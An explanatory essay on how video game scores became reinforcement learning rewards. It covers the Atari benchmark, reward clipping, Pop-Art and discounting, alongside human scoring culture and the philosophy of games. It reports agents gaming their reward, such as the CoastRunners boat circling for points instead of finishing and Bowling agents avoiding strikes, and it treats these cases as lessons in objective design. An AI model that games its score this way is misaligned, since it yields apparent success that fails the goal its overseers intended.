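# Video game scores as training objectives for machines

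## How game scores became the objective for learning programs

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a program that learned to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game, and scored on average 20 percent more than human players. It did this by circling in a lagoon and hitting the same three targets each time they reappeared, without finishing the race.

Designers put scores in video games for the people who play them. Since about 2013, artificial intelligence (AI) researchers have also used the score as the quantity a learning program tries to increase during training, and afterwards as the measure of how well the program plays. This often works, and programs trained on only the screen image and the score have learned to play dozens of games. It can fail when the score doesn't match the goal of the game. The boat-racing game CoastRunners, for example, awards points for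 hitting targets along the route, while most people take the goal to be winning the race.

### Learning from reward

The training method is reinforcement learning, which means learning by trial and error from a numerical signal. The program, called the agent, observes the game and chooses an action. It then receives a new observation and a number, called the reward, and chooses again. The agent's rule for choosing an action in each situation is its policy, and training changes the policy to increase the total reward. An episode is one play of the game, which ends at game over or at a time limit the researchers set.

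An agent that took the largest reward on offer at every moment would play badly, because many good moves earn nothing until later. So the agent maximises the return, G, which is the sum of the rewards still to come, usually with later ones counted for less:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the reward for the next step, r₂ the reward for the step after it, and so on. The discount factor γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1. Suppose a game has three steps left. The agent can shoot a nearby target for 5 points now and get nothing afterwards, or it can take two steps to cross the screen and hit a target worth 10 points on the third. With γ = 0.9, the near target gives a return of 5 and the far one gives 0 + 0.9 × 0 + 0.81 × 10 = 8.1, so crossing the screen is better. With γ = 0.5, the far target gives only 0.25 × 10 = 2.5, so shooting the near one is better. The researcher's choice of γ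 can therefore change which move is better even when the game and its points stay the same.

If γ is 1 and each reward is the change in the score, the intermediate scores cancel and the return is the final score minus the starting score.

The agent has to estimate these returns. In Q-learning, the method behind the best-known Atari results, it estimates the return that would follow each available action. After every step it moves the estimate for the action just taken towards the reward received plus γ times the highest estimate in the new situation. In the example with γ = 0.9, over many plays, the estimate for the final shot rises to 10, then the estimate for the step before it to 9, and then the estimate for setting off across the screen to 8.1. During training the agent takes some actions at random, since otherwise it might never discover the far target.

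The learning procedure works the same way whatever the reward stands for. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's standard textbook, sets out the field's working assumption, the "reward hypothesis", which holds that everything people mean by goals and purposes can be thought of as maximising the expected total of a single number that the agent receives. The hypothesis claims only that a suitable number exists, so a number that happens to be available may not be suitable. The chapter says that a chess agent should be rewarded only for winning, because an agent rewarded for taking pieces might find a way to take them even at the cost of losing the game. Many video game scores do what the chapter warns against, since they award points for each enemy shot or coin collected along the way.

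### From Atari to NetHack

Researchers used games to test AI long before anyone trained a program on game scores. In *Measuring Intelligence through Games*, Schaul, Togelius and Schmidhuber (2011) credit Arthur Samuel's checkers program with what is arguably the first reinforcement learning algorithm. Checkers ends in a win, a loss or a draw, so it is fairly easy to decide what to reward.

Schaul and colleagues proposed testing a program's general intelligence on a large sample of games of every kind, so they needed a definition of a game. They adapted one from the game scholar Jesper Juul, who describes a game as a system of rules with a quantifiable outcome and a player who exerts effort and feels attached to that outcome. They kept the quantifiable outcome but removed the player, reasoning that a test of intelligence cannot presuppose an intelligent player. They also assumed that every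 environment produces a numerical reward and that an intelligent agent's goal is to maximise it. These choices were sensible for their purpose, but without Juul's player, the definition no longer required the outcome to matter to anyone.

*The Arcade Learning Environment* (Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, 2012) implemented the general idea in software. The paper appeared in a journal in 2013, the date usually cited. The Arcade Learning Environment, or ALE, runs games for the Atari 2600, a home console released in 1977 with more than 500 titles. An emulator plays them at up to 6,000 frames a second, a hundred times the normal speed. The agent receives the screen, 160 pixels by 210, and can take the 18 actions that a joystick and one button allow. For each game, a layer of code finds the score and detects when the game has ended. The reward is typically the change in score from one frame to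 the next, so an agent trained to maximize its total reward is trained to maximize the game score.

Bellemare and colleagues meant the ALE as a test of general ability, so they tuned their agents on five games and then tried them on fifty others picked at random. The learning agents beat simple baselines, such as pressing buttons at random, in 40 of the 55 games, but no single method did well in all of them.

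A result from the AI company DeepMind made the platform famous. In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) combined Q-learning with a deep neural network that takes in raw pixels and outputs an estimated return for each action. They used the same network design and learning algorithm for seven games, with almost identical settings. In Space Invaders, the agent had to look at every third frame instead of every fourth, because the lasers blink and were otherwise invisible to it. The agent received the screen image, the available actions, a signal when the game ended and the change in score, but not the rules or a list of the objects on the screen. During training, the researchers reduced every gain in score to 1 and every loss to -1.

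On three games it scored higher than an expert human player who had spent about two hours on each: 168 points to 31 in Breakout, 470 to 368 in Enduro, and 20 to −3 in Pong. On others it scored far lower than the expert, averaging 1,705 points to 28,010 in Seaquest, a submarine game. Mnih and colleagues attributed such gaps to those games needing a strategy that extends over a long time.

DeepMind's 2015 follow-up paper in *Nature* covered 49 games. *From Pixels to Actions* (Kumaran and Hassabis, 2015) reports that the agent outdid earlier machine learning methods on 43 of them. On more than half of the games, it passed 75 percent of a professional games tester's level, on a scale where random play counts as zero. In Breakout, where the player uses a bouncing ball to knock out a wall of bricks, the agent learned to dig a tunnel at one end so that the ball would clear bricks from behind. This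 raised the score and was also what a spectator would call clever play, so it is easy to see why people trusted the score. Researchers took up the ALE so widely that *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) had to sort through the many ways they were evaluating agents on it.

The next step was to use far more games. OpenAI's *Universe* (2016) announced a platform of the same name on 5 December 2016, meant to train a single agent to carry experience from one task to the next. The agent looks at a screen and operates a virtual keyboard and mouse, so in principle any program a person can use can be used for training. The first release included 1,000 Flash games (small browser games), chosen from more than 30,000. Clark (2016), in *Import AI*, a newsletter by one of the people behind the launch, saw the project as a sign that competition in AI was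 moving from static datasets to environments and computing power.

Rewards were the bottleneck. In the ALE, someone had located the score in each game. Flash games store their scores in too many different ways for that, so OpenAI trained a neural network to read the score off the screen and pass it to the agent. Even so, only 100 of the 1,000 games had a reward at launch. OpenAI asked developers to contribute more, and said good candidates had an on-screen number that software could read as a reward, or some other well-defined objective. The first criterion required only that a program could read the number. It is easy to skip checking what a game gives points for when there are hundreds of games to get through. Sixteen days after the launch, OpenAI described the CoastRunners experiment, which ran in Universe, and explained that the team had assumed the score would reflect the goal of finishing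 the race.

StarCraft II is a strategy game in which two players gather resources, build armies and try to destroy each other's buildings. In *StarCraft II*, Vinyals, Ewalds and colleagues (2017) released tools for training agents on the game and offered a choice of two rewards. One is 1 for a win, 0 for a tie and −1 for a loss, given only when the match ends. They call it "the real reward that we care about". The other is the change in the score that Blizzard, the game's maker, shows players after a match. That score depends on the player's resources, units and buildings. This second reward gives the agent something to learn from throughout a match that may last thousands of steps, and it correlates "to some extent" with winning.

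NetHack is a dungeon game from 1987, drawn in text characters, in which the player must descend through more than fifty levels, fetch an amulet and carry it back up to offer to a god. In *The NetHack Learning Environment*, Küttler, Nardelli and colleagues (2020) thought that no learning agent would manage this in the foreseeable future, so they recommended comparing agents by score in the meantime, as a "sensible proxy for incremental progress". A proxy is a measurable quantity that stands in for the intended goal. The NetHack score rises with the depth the player reaches, the monsters killed and the gold collected, among other things. *BALROG* (2024) later included NetHack among several games used to test language models.

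### Why researchers wanted games

Games appealed to researchers partly because they take few resources to run, often run faster than real time, and can be run in exactly the same form in another laboratory. Togelius (2016), in *AI Researchers, Video Games Are Your Friends!*, argued that video games make better tests of AI than classic board games, especially when one program has to play many of them. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) add in *AI Finds A Way* that designers spend years refining a game so that it draws people into learning difficult skills, often ones that researchers would like a machine to have.

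Two items on a list by Vinyals and colleagues matter most here. The first is that games have "clear objective measures of success". The second is that people outside the laboratory made them hard and interesting for human players, so a researcher cannot quietly adjust the problem until the algorithm succeeds. Bellemare and colleagues had made the second point in 2012, when they asked for test problems from an independent party, free of experimenter's bias. They complained that the problems used in AI competitions came mostly from the research community and reflected whatever it was already working on.

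The worry about bias was a real one, and borrowing games designed by outsiders was a good answer to it. But it weakens the other reason for using games, that their scores are clear objectives. Arcade designers chose scoring rules to keep people playing. Nobody has bent those rules in the algorithm's favour, but nobody has checked that they describe what the agent should achieve either. A score is clear in the sense that two laboratories will read the same figure off the same screen, but whether a high figure amounts to success varies from game to game. Winning at StarCraft II is success by anyone's standard, whereas scoring points in a boat race may not be.

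### What "playing well" can mean

"Plays well" covers at least five different achievements, and claims about game-playing agents often slide from one to another.

The ALE measures the average number of points an agent scores per episode. In a shooting game, score tends to rise with survival time, since a player who stays alive can keep earning points. But an agent can also survive by declining to play. In Tennis, for example, it could refuse to serve and keep the game going forever, which is partly why the ALE allows a limit on episode length.

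Finishing a game means reaching an end that the game sets, such as the finish line in CoastRunners or the offering of the amulet in NetHack. Space Invaders has no such end, because another wave of invaders always follows. Finishing does not always require a high score. Küttler and colleagues note that expert NetHack players can win the game while keeping their score as low as possible.

In Pong, the reward tracks a player's margin over the opponent, so scoring high is almost the same as winning. This makes Pong an unusually safe game to train on. In StarCraft II, by contrast, a player can have the larger stockpile of resources and still lose the match.

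Playing as a good human would is the hardest of the five to pin down, because it concerns how the agent plays as well as the result. In a test of Universe, OpenAI ran Pong at four times its normal speed. On a scale from −21 to 21, the agent scored +17 and people scored −11. OpenAI attributed the gap to the game's speed, so the comparison reflects human reflexes more than skill at Pong. To avoid such an advantage, Vinyals and colleagues had their StarCraft agents act about 180 times a minute, a rate they thought reasonable for an intermediate player. Even when speeds match, Bellemare and colleagues' remark that humans often play games without trying to maximise the score still applies, so an agent may outscore a person who had a different aim.

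## What a score does for a human player

Players may use the score even if they aren't trying to maximise it. It shows how the current attempt is going and lets players compare results afterwards. In many arcade games, it also affects how long the attempt can last.

### Points in the arcade

Asteroids, which Atari released in 1979, shows how much a designer can do with a few point values. The player steers a ship among drifting rocks and shoots them. The Stacks Reader's *Invasion of the Asteroids*, a magazine feature on the game, lists 20 points for a large asteroid, 50 for a medium one and 100 for a small one. A large asteroid splits into two medium ones, and each medium one splits into two small ones, so clearing a large asteroid earns 20 + 2 × 50 + 4 × 100 = 520 points. The small rocks account for 400 of those points, but the player has to fill the screen with them before collecting the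 points.

Flying saucers also cross the screen and shoot. A large saucer fires at random and is worth 200 points, while a small one aims at the player and is worth 1,000. Arcade Blogger's *Atari Asteroids* (2018), a history of Ed Logg's work on the design, credits the ship's gentle glide with giving players the right balance between control and danger. The score gives players a reason to accept some of that danger, since one small saucer, the most dangerous thing in the game, is worth nearly as much as two large asteroids and all their fragments.

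Points also let the player play for longer. The player starts with three to five ships, depending on the machine's settings, and gains another for every 10,000 points, according to doc.surf's *Asteroids (video game)*. Shooting ten small saucers earns enough points for an extra ship. So even someone who doesn't care about the final total has a practical reason to want points.

An arcade's owner sometimes wants shorter games. A coin buys ships rather than minutes, so the machine's income depends on how quickly players lose their ships. Asteroids gets harder as it goes on, because small saucers appear more often and their aim improves after 35,000 points. Extra ships let a good player continue, but the rising difficulty should eventually end the game and free the machine for the next coin.

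Very good players could get around this arrangement. Adilman (1983), in *Videogames*, repeats a report that 15-year-old Steven Juraszek played Defender for 16 hours and 34 minutes on one 25-cent coin. He scored 15,963,100 points, or about 16,000 a minute, and ate pizza slices that others held in front of his face. He told the reporter he could have bought a car or something with the money he had spent on games.

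Juraszek's game ended when he lost his last ship, and most arcade games end in a similar way. In Missile Command, the player defends cities from incoming missiles, and the attacks continue until the cities are gone. The machine then displays "The End" (Tedium, 2021). No player can save the cities for good, so the score distinguishes a long defence from a short one. The original Breakout does have an end of sorts. A player who clears its two walls of bricks has won or, as Game Developer more carefully puts it, has "earned the highest possible score". Infocom's text adventures, by contrast, had stories to finish and used points to mark progress through them.

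A score can make a player want another go. At a 1981 workshop on educational computing, the researcher Allan Collins analysed Missile Command and proposed a "hindsight principle". As Malone and Levin (1983) report it in *Microcomputers in Education*, an activity motivates people more when they can see at the end how they might have done slightly better. A score 200 points short of yesterday's helps a player see this, especially if they remember missing a saucer.

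Scores also let players learn from each other. Some of the educational games at the workshop had a "Hall of Fame" that stored the complete games of high scorers so other pupils could study them. The organisers called this a kind of "industrial espionage". Studying the games taught the rest of the class the winning methods, along with some of the mathematics the games were meant to teach.

### Malone's experiments

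Thomas Malone, then at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, studied what made computer games fun, hoping to use the same features in teaching. In his first study he asked schoolchildren with up to two years' experience of computer games which ones they preferred. The survey covered 65 pupils from kindergarten to eighth grade, according to Megalextoria's page on the magazine issue, *Byte (December 1981)*. Malone (1980), in *What Makes Things Fun to Learn?*, reports that preference correlated most strongly with whether the game had a goal. Score-keeping also correlated with popularity, as did sound effects, randomness and a need for quick responses, according to Rasch (2001), in *TECH*, a second-hand summary posted to a mailing list.

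A correlation of this kind compares whole games, and games that keep score may differ from the others in many ways. In his next two studies, Malone addressed this problem by removing features one at a time from games that children already liked, to see which removals most affected each game's appeal. The games were Breakout and Darts. In Darts, children estimate positions on a number line, type them in as fractions and watch arrows fly at balloons. According to Rasch, the features Malone removed from Darts included the scoring and the music.

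In Darts, boys seemed to like the fantasy of arrows popping balloons, but girls seemed to dislike it and preferred a version with music. In a further test with the psychologist Mark Lepper, children could leave for another game, Hangman, at any time. Children given the full Darts game played almost 50 percent longer than those given a plain drill with the same exercises. But when playing time was held equal, Rasch reports, the two versions taught about the same amount.

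A score can keep the outcome of a game uncertain for both novices and experts. Malone thought that a game needs a goal that the player may or may not reach, because a player who is sure to win or sure to lose gets bored. One remedy is to offer goals at more than one level. In Breakout, the basic goal is to destroy the bricks, and a score can supply a "metagoal" of doing so efficiently. Malone noted that beginners, who have little hope of clearing the wall, can play for a long time just to beat a previous score until clearing it becomes a reasonable aim.

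He also pointed out that Breakout's display shows players both their goal and how well they are doing. In a 1982 paper quoted in O'Reilly's *What We Can Learn from Games*, he listed the missing bricks as an example of the performance feedback that players need. This makes it harder to measure what points contribute, because a person could still see that half the wall was gone if the digits were removed from the screen. Agents trained on Breakout saw the same wall, but their reward came only from the numerical score.

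Malone presented his principles as intuitions and rules of thumb for designers, not as laws of motivation. His studies support the narrower point that a score is one of several sources of enjoyment, and that its value depends on the game and the player.

Later experiments with Breakout changed what earned points. StudioLab, a design research group at Delft University of Technology, describes two multiplayer versions with identical controls, visuals and task. In one, players scored only if they took turns hitting the ball. In the other, whoever hit the ball got the points. The researchers did not tell participants the rules, or that the rules differed, because they wanted to find out whether scoring alone could evoke cooperation or competition. Vegt, Visch and colleagues, also at Delft, built two sets of Breakout rules for a similar purpose and found that players' reports differed between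 them. Such reports are weaker evidence than a record of what players did, but they suggest that changing the scoring can make Breakout a different game for its players, even when nothing else on the screen changes.

### Adopting a goal for the sake of the game

The philosopher Bernard Suits gave the classic explanation of why anyone would care about 1,000 points for an imaginary saucer. In *The Grasshopper* (1978), he called playing a game "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". On his account, every game has a goal that can be described without mentioning the game, such as getting a ball into a hole, and rules that forbid the most efficient ways of reaching it. A golfer may not carry the ball to the hole and drop it in. Players accept this restriction because it makes golf possible.

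In Breakout, points matter to the player only when the player earns them with the paddle and ball. Someone could clear the wall from the screen by switching the machine off, or get a high score by asking the owner to open the cabinet and change the number, but neither would be playing the game.

Some games don't set a goal, which is an objection to Suits's definition. Malone could find a correlation between having a goal and being popular only because some of the games in his survey lacked one, and Suits's definition would exclude those. A defender of Suits can reply that players often supply the goal themselves, as Malone said of people using Logo, a programming system in which it is easy to think of things for a moving "turtle" to do. That reply saves the definition, but it means the goal of a game may be something its designer never wrote down.

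C. Thi Nguyen, a philosopher at the University of Utah, built on Suits in *Games: Agency as Art* (2020). He distinguished two motives for trying to win. In achievement play, a person wants the win itself or something it brings, such as prize money. In striving play, a person takes on the aim of winning in order to experience the struggle. A striving player really does try to win, but can drop that aim when the game is over. In Nguyen's view, designers work with this ability to take on an aim and then drop it. They decide what players will care about during the game, by choosing what counts as winning, and what players can do to pursue it.

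Nguyen's best argument that striving play exists is based on what he calls stupid games. In Twister, players put their hands and feet on coloured spots until somebody falls over. The fall is the funny part, but only if everyone was trying to stay up. So people can sincerely try for a result that isn't what they want most. Likewise, an Asteroids player can be desperate for another 10,000 points during a game and not care about the total an hour later.

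The same readiness to adopt a goal can cause trouble outside games. Nguyen calls it "value capture" when people with rich and subtle values enter a setting that offers a simplified version of them, typically a number, and they come to pursue that version instead. His second book on the subject, *The Score*, published in January 2026, uses his own career as an example, which 99% Invisible recounts in its episode on the book. Nobody told him to care about rankings in philosophy, but everyone around him talked in those terms, and he began to assume that success meant rising in them. He grew so bored with his writing that he nearly left the profession, but then he gave up on the metrics and followed his curiosity.

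According to Publishers Weekly's review of *The Score*, Nguyen believes that scoring in games and sports creates conditions in which players solve problems creatively, whereas scoring in institutions produces rigid policies and distorts values. Kirkus Reviews contrasts two of the book's opening examples, the prestige of academic journals and rock climbing, where a friend advised him to "just savor the movement". Climbing also has difficulty rankings, but a climber who stops enjoying a route can choose another, while an academic can't easily choose a different ranking. This is part of the reason scoring affects them differently.

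The two settings differ less sharply than this suggests. Malone observed that goals engage people's self-esteem, so success in a game can make them feel better about themselves and failure can make them feel worse. He thought this was often true even of gambling that depends entirely on chance. If so, many players don't fully drop the goal when the game ends. Nguyen can accept this, since he says only that striving play is possible and common, and he has a separate category for people who want the win itself. But his account leaves open how many people in a 1981 arcade were striving in his sense.

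*Mind at Play* (1983), by the psychologists Geoffrey and Elizabeth Loftus, gave a less flattering explanation of why people kept playing. It drew on research into reinforcement, in which animals and people repeat actions that have brought rewards, and often persist longest when the rewards come irregularly. On this view, a player may keep feeding coins into a machine without having chosen the struggle. Others worried about the effect on players' values. Tedium quotes the psychologist Carl Rogers, who argued in 1982 that video games were "making nuclear war thinkable" by treating it as just a game. His argument implies that players keep the game's point of view after they stop playing. The Loftuses were more cautious and asked for further research.

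These objections show that people can become fixated on a score in a game, as they can in a university department. But people can also step back and decide that a way of earning points is unfair or dull, and players did this often enough to write rules about it.

### Hunting saucers

In Asteroids, the ship and its shots can fly off one edge of the screen and reappear at the opposite edge. The saucers' shots could also cross the edge, but the saucers aimed at the ship's position on the screen even when the path across the edge was shorter. In the original design the saucers started shooting as soon as they appeared, but the developers made them wait before the game was released. The delay and the limit on aiming together gave players an advantage.

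In Asteroids, players used a trick they called lurking. They destroyed all but one or two rocks, then waited near the edge of the screen. When a saucer came in from the far side, they shot it across the boundary before it could do much harm. They left a rock because destroying the last one would have started a new, more crowded wave. As doc.surf explains, a player could accumulate points indefinitely this way with little risk. A small saucer was worth 1,000 points, and every ten kills earned another ship, which made up for ships lost to mistakes.

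It is hard to say whether a lurking player was playing badly. Suits described a trifler, who obeys the rules without trying to reach the goal, and a cheat, who wants the goal and breaks the rules. The lurker was neither, since the program allowed every shot and the player was trying hard to score. If the goal of Asteroids is a high score, lurking was excellent play that took nerve and good timing, but if the goal is to clear the rocks, the lurker had stopped pursuing it.

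Arcade operators complained because they were losing revenue while one customer played for hours on a single coin. The score still worked well for players seeking a record, but it no longer paced the session. Atari responded to the operators' complaints with a replacement memory chip containing a corrected program.

The company then went further in a sequel, Asteroids Deluxe, which reached arcades in March 1981. Its designers wanted to stop saucer hunting, and among other changes they added a "killer satellite" that breaks into pieces when hit. The pieces chase the ship, so a player can't wait quietly at the edge of the screen. Not every change had this purpose. ExoticA's *Lost In Translation/Asteroids Deluxe* also lists a shield that lasts 10 to 12 seconds per ship, which replaced the button that made the ship jump to a random spot, and automatic fire while the player holds down the fire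 button.

### Rules against farming points

Most games never got a sequel that closed their loopholes, and once people began to compare scores between towns, someone had to decide which scores counted. Walter Day, who ran an arcade called Twin Galaxies, often made that decision. bit-tech's *Twin Galaxies starts charging for score submissions* describes how record-keeping gradually took over from running the arcade. Magazines used his data for their high-score tables, and he served as an assistant editor of the 1984 *Guinness World Records*.

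Even honest scores are comparable only when the machines use the same settings, because an arcade owner can change how many lives a coin buys by flipping small switches inside the cabinet. A contributor to TASVideos, a site for game runs made with software tools, explains that arcade score groups generally require the factory settings. For certain games, the groups add rules to stop players from endlessly repeating a loop that earns points.

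Players call such loops leeching or farming. Twin Galaxies defines leeching as collecting extra points through activities that don't contribute to reaching the next stage, when nothing prevents the player from going on. A January 2024 article on high scores in Old School Gamer Magazine quotes this definition, along with a broader requirement that players attempt to progress within the "generally accepted intended spirit and direction of the game". By that standard, the boat circling in CoastRunners was leeching. The rule depends on whether the player is trying to progress, which the score doesn't measure.

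The magazine's writer, who holds scoring records himself, gives an example from P.O.W.: Prisoners of War, a fighting game with no time limit. Most of the game has a fixed number of enemies, and therefore a fixed number of points. But the player can enter certain doorways as often as he likes, and the enemies inside come back every time. A player could keep beating the same two enemies behind the first doorway until the score reached its maximum or he got too bored or tired to continue. The writer finds this a lame way to play, and says it would turn the record into a test of endurance, or make it meaningless if several people reached the maximum.

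He also calls the ban on leeching the "most ambiguous and subjective rule in the scoring world". A player may have a good reason to go back through a doorway, such as picking up a weapon, and the enemies inside give points either way. So record-keepers often set a limit for each game on how many times a player may re-enter such areas. Twin Galaxies also has a tournament category that ends at the fifth lost life, which rules out many strategies that use up extra lives. These limits are easier to enforce than a rule about the spirit of the game, but somebody who knows the game has to write each one, usually after a player has found the loophole. The writer admits that with the glitches and tricks banned, a skilled run can last for hours and be rather boring to watch, although he finds it more fun to plan and play.

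Arcade scores could be loose measures because much else affected how people used them. Players got tired of repeating themselves, and many took pride in a record only if other players would respect how they had earned it. When an exploit spread anyway, record-keepers could reject the score, and the manufacturer could change the game if the exploit was losing its customers money. None of these limits apply to an agent that receives only the change in score. It doesn't get bored with repetition or care what other players think, and the researchers who train it want the game to stay exactly as it is.

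## Turning a scoreboard into a training signal

Researchers change the score before it reaches the agent, but leave the game itself unchanged. In the usual Atari set-up, software reads the score from the console's memory, calculates how many points the agent has just gained, and limits that number to between −1 and 1. The learning algorithm then gives later rewards less weight and ignores any that would come after the episode ends. Any of these steps can change which way of playing is best, so an agent that plays strangely may be maximising something other than the game's score.

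### Reading the score

An Atari 2600 game keeps its score in a few of the console's 128 bytes of working memory. Games of this period often stored the score as decimal digits, two to a byte, so a six-digit score took three bytes. An emulator can read those bytes after every frame, which is much more reliable than reading digits off the screen, as Universe had to do with Flash games. But somebody has to find the right bytes first. To add a game to the ALE, Bellemare and colleagues explain, a programmer writes one function to calculate the reward and another to check whether the game has ended.

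If Sₜ is the score after frame t, the reward is usually

rₜ = Sₜ − Sₜ₋₁

Some games need a different rule. Pong shows two scores, for example, so the agent gets 1 for winning a point and −1 for losing one. Most Atari agents choose an action every fourth frame, and the reward for each choice is the total change in score over those four frames.

The subtraction leaves out anything the game doesn't give points for. In River Raid, a player can shoot a fuel container for immediate points or collect it and stay in the air longer. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde, 2019) reports that agents failed to recognise the fuel as useful and died quickly. A person knows what fuel is for, but the agent can learn its value only from the extra points that a longer flight eventually brings.

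The function that detects the end of the game can also be wrong. The *ALE Release Notes* (2026) from the Farama Foundation, which now maintains the software, list repairs to the end-of-game signal in Q*bert in 2017 and Chopper Command in 2022, and to the count of lives in Gravitar in 2019. These faults were in code that researchers had added, so a person playing the original cartridge would never have encountered them.

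### Clipping

Atari games award points on very different scales. A point in Pong is worth 1, while a single ghost in Ms. Pac-Man can be worth 1,600. This makes it hard to train on both games with the same settings, because Q-learning corrects its estimates in proportion to their errors:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here Q(s, a) is the estimated return for taking action a in situation s, and s′ is the situation that follows. The maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′. The step size α sets what fraction of the error each update corrects. With α = 0.1, an error of 1 moves the estimate by 0.1, and an error of 1,600 moves it by 160. The problem is worse in a neural network, where doubling the scale of the values quadruples the changes to the lower layers (van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues, 2016, *Learning values across many orders of magnitude*).

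Mnih and colleagues wanted one step size for all their games, which is why they clipped the rewards:

r′ = max(−1, min(1, r))

They warned that this might hurt performance, since the agent could no longer tell a large reward from a small one.

Clipping changes nothing in Pong. It would also do no harm in a game where every hit was worth 50 points, because it would shrink all the rewards by the same factor. It causes problems when a single game has both small and large rewards. Atari scores go up in whole points, so every gain is at least 1 and becomes exactly 1 after clipping. If the agent never loses points, it then maximises how often it scores, regardless of how many points it gets each time.

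In Ms. Pac-Man, the player steers through a maze eating pellets while ghosts give chase. After eating a power pellet, the player can briefly eat the ghosts too, and each one is worth twice as much as the last. Four ghosts are worth 200 + 400 + 800 + 1,600 = 3,000 points. An ordinary pellet is worth 10 points in the arcade game and, according to van Hasselt and colleagues, 25 in the Atari version. The four ghosts are therefore worth 300 pellets at the arcade value or 120 at the Atari value, but clipping counts each ghost and each pellet as 1, so the four ghosts are then worth four pellets.

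Suppose the agent has time either to catch all four ghosts or to eat 20 pellets. The ghosts are worth 3,000 points in the game and the pellets at most 500, but clipping the rewards makes the ghosts worth 4 and the pellets 20, so the agent should eat the pellets.

This isn't obviously a bad way to play. Sledge and Príncipe (2017), in *Analysis of Agent Expertise in Ms. Pac-Man using Value-of-Information-based Policies*, describe the player's objective as clearing the maze of pellets while avoiding the ghosts, and treat eating ghosts as a way to boost the score. An agent that doesn't try to eat ghosts may be quite good at clearing mazes. But researchers report the unclipped score, and this agent misses the things worth the most points.

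Bowling is a clearer failure, because players of the real sport also want strikes. Toromanoff and colleagues found that the agent learned to avoid strikes and spares. Clipping reduces the single 300-point reward for a perfect run of strikes to 1, so the agent did better by knocking pins down one by one. Two balls that each hit a few pins can produce two rewards, while a strike produces one.

### Training on the full score

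To train without clipping, van Hasselt and colleagues developed a method called Pop-Art. It keeps a running average μ of the values the network is trying to predict, along with their standard deviation σ, which measures how widely they spread. The network learns to predict the rescaled value

(Y − μ) / σ

where Y is the return it should have predicted. Multiplying the network's output by σ and adding μ gives a prediction in game points again.

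When σ changes, the same network output represents a different predicted return. Suppose μ is 0, σ is 10 and the network outputs 5 for some situation, which means a predicted return of 50. If the agent then discovers much larger rewards and σ rises to 100, the same output would mean 500, although nothing about that situation has changed. Pop-Art avoids this by adjusting the last layer of the network whenever σ changes, so that the output drops to 0.5 and the prediction stays at 50.

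Unlike clipping, this rescaling keeps the proportions between rewards, so a 1,600-point ghost is still worth 64 pellets of 25 points each. It also made the size of updates more similar across games, as van Hasselt and colleagues intended. Without clipping or Pop-Art, typical updates differed between games by a factor of more than a million, so no single step size could suit them all. Clipping reduced that factor to almost ten thousand, and Pop-Art reduced it to less than a hundred.

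They tested Pop-Art on 57 Atari games with Double DQN, an improved version of DeepMind's original agent. They trained the agents on 200 million frames per game, then averaged their scores over 100 episodes of up to 30 minutes. In Ms. Pac-Man, the Pop-Art agent learned to hunt ghosts and scored 4,964 points, compared with 2,711 for the agent with clipped rewards. The table shows some of the games where the two agents' scores differed most, along with Bowling. The human scores come from the same paper.

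| Game | Clipped rewards | Pop-Art | Human |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Ms. Pac-Man | 2,711 | 4,964 | 6,952 |
| Centipede | 5,409 | 49,066 | 12,017 |
| Gopher | 14,841 | 56,218 | 2,413 |
| Bowling | 68 | 102 | 161 |
| Time Pilot | 8,339 | 4,870 | 5,229 |
| Video Pinball | 309,942 | 56,287 | 17,668 |
| Star Gunner | 60,142 | 589 | 10,250 |

The Pop-Art agent did at least as well as the clipped one in 32 of the 57 games. The median difference was only 0.4 percentage points on the human-normalised scale, where random play is 0% and the human reference is 100%. The mean difference was 34 points, so a few very large gains raised the average. In Star Gunner, the Pop-Art agent scored less than the 664 points that random play earned.

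Oddly, an agent trained on the real points can score lower than one trained on clipped points. In Time Pilot, the Pop-Art agent learned to shoot a mothership quickly, which earned a lot of points and took it to the next level. The clipped agent ignored the mothership and shot at anything that moved, which was safer and scored more over a whole game. Van Hasselt and colleagues thought this was partly because both agents looked only a dozen or so seconds ahead, so the Pop-Art agent pursued the real points over too short a period.

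### How far ahead the agent looks

The short view came from the discount factor, which was γ = 0.99 for both agents. An agent that acts on every fourth frame makes 15 decisions a second, and each decision before a reward arrives cuts its value by 1 percent. A reward 10 seconds away counts for 0.99¹⁵⁰, or about 22 percent of its value. At 30 seconds it counts for about 1 percent, so a 1,600-point ghost half a minute away is worth roughly 17 points now, which is less than one pellet on van Hasselt and colleagues' figures.

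Researchers report results as the total points scored in an episode, without discounting. *On Inductive Biases in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hessel, van Hasselt and colleagues, 2019) points out that many agents train on a different objective from the one used to evaluate them. It calls this "sculpting the agent's objective" and gives clipping and discounting as the two main examples.

The obvious remedy, setting γ to 1, works badly. In a small test, Hessel and colleagues put an agent in the middle of a row of nine positions. It lost 1 point for each step left, earned slightly more for each step right than for the previous one, and earned a further 9 points for reaching the right-hand end. Going right is the best plan whatever the discount factor, but the agent learned best with γ between 0.5 and 0.9, so the discount was affecting how easily it learned.

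They found the same difficulty in 57 Atari games. An agent trained on undiscounted returns performed very poorly overall but did well in a few games. One was Bowling, where it beat Rainbow, an agent that combines six improvements to DeepMind's original method. This suggests that clipping wasn't the only problem in Bowling. A strike earns a bonus that depends on the next balls, so it is worth less to an agent with a short horizon. A short horizon would also help explain why Pop-Art, which kept γ at 0.99, still scored well below the human player.

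Hessel and colleagues' solution was to let the agent adjust its discount factor, γ, during training. The agent updates its policy using the current γ, checks the result against undiscounted returns on new experience, and then moves γ in the direction that would have improved the update. The values it settled on varied a lot between games. An agent looks ahead roughly 1/(1 − γ) steps, which is 100 steps for γ = 0.99. This horizon rose to almost 1,000 steps or more in Robotank and Bank Heist, but fell during training in Surround and Double Dunk. Overall, the adjustable discount did slightly better than a fixed one that researchers had tuned for Atari.

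Clipping was harder to replace. In the same experiments, agents with clipped rewards clearly outperformed agents with Pop-Art overall, although Pop-Art again did much better in a few games such as Centipede. Since Pop-Art also handles the size of rewards, Hessel and colleagues suspected that clipping helped in another way. In many Atari games, scoring frequently may be a good goal and an easier one to learn.

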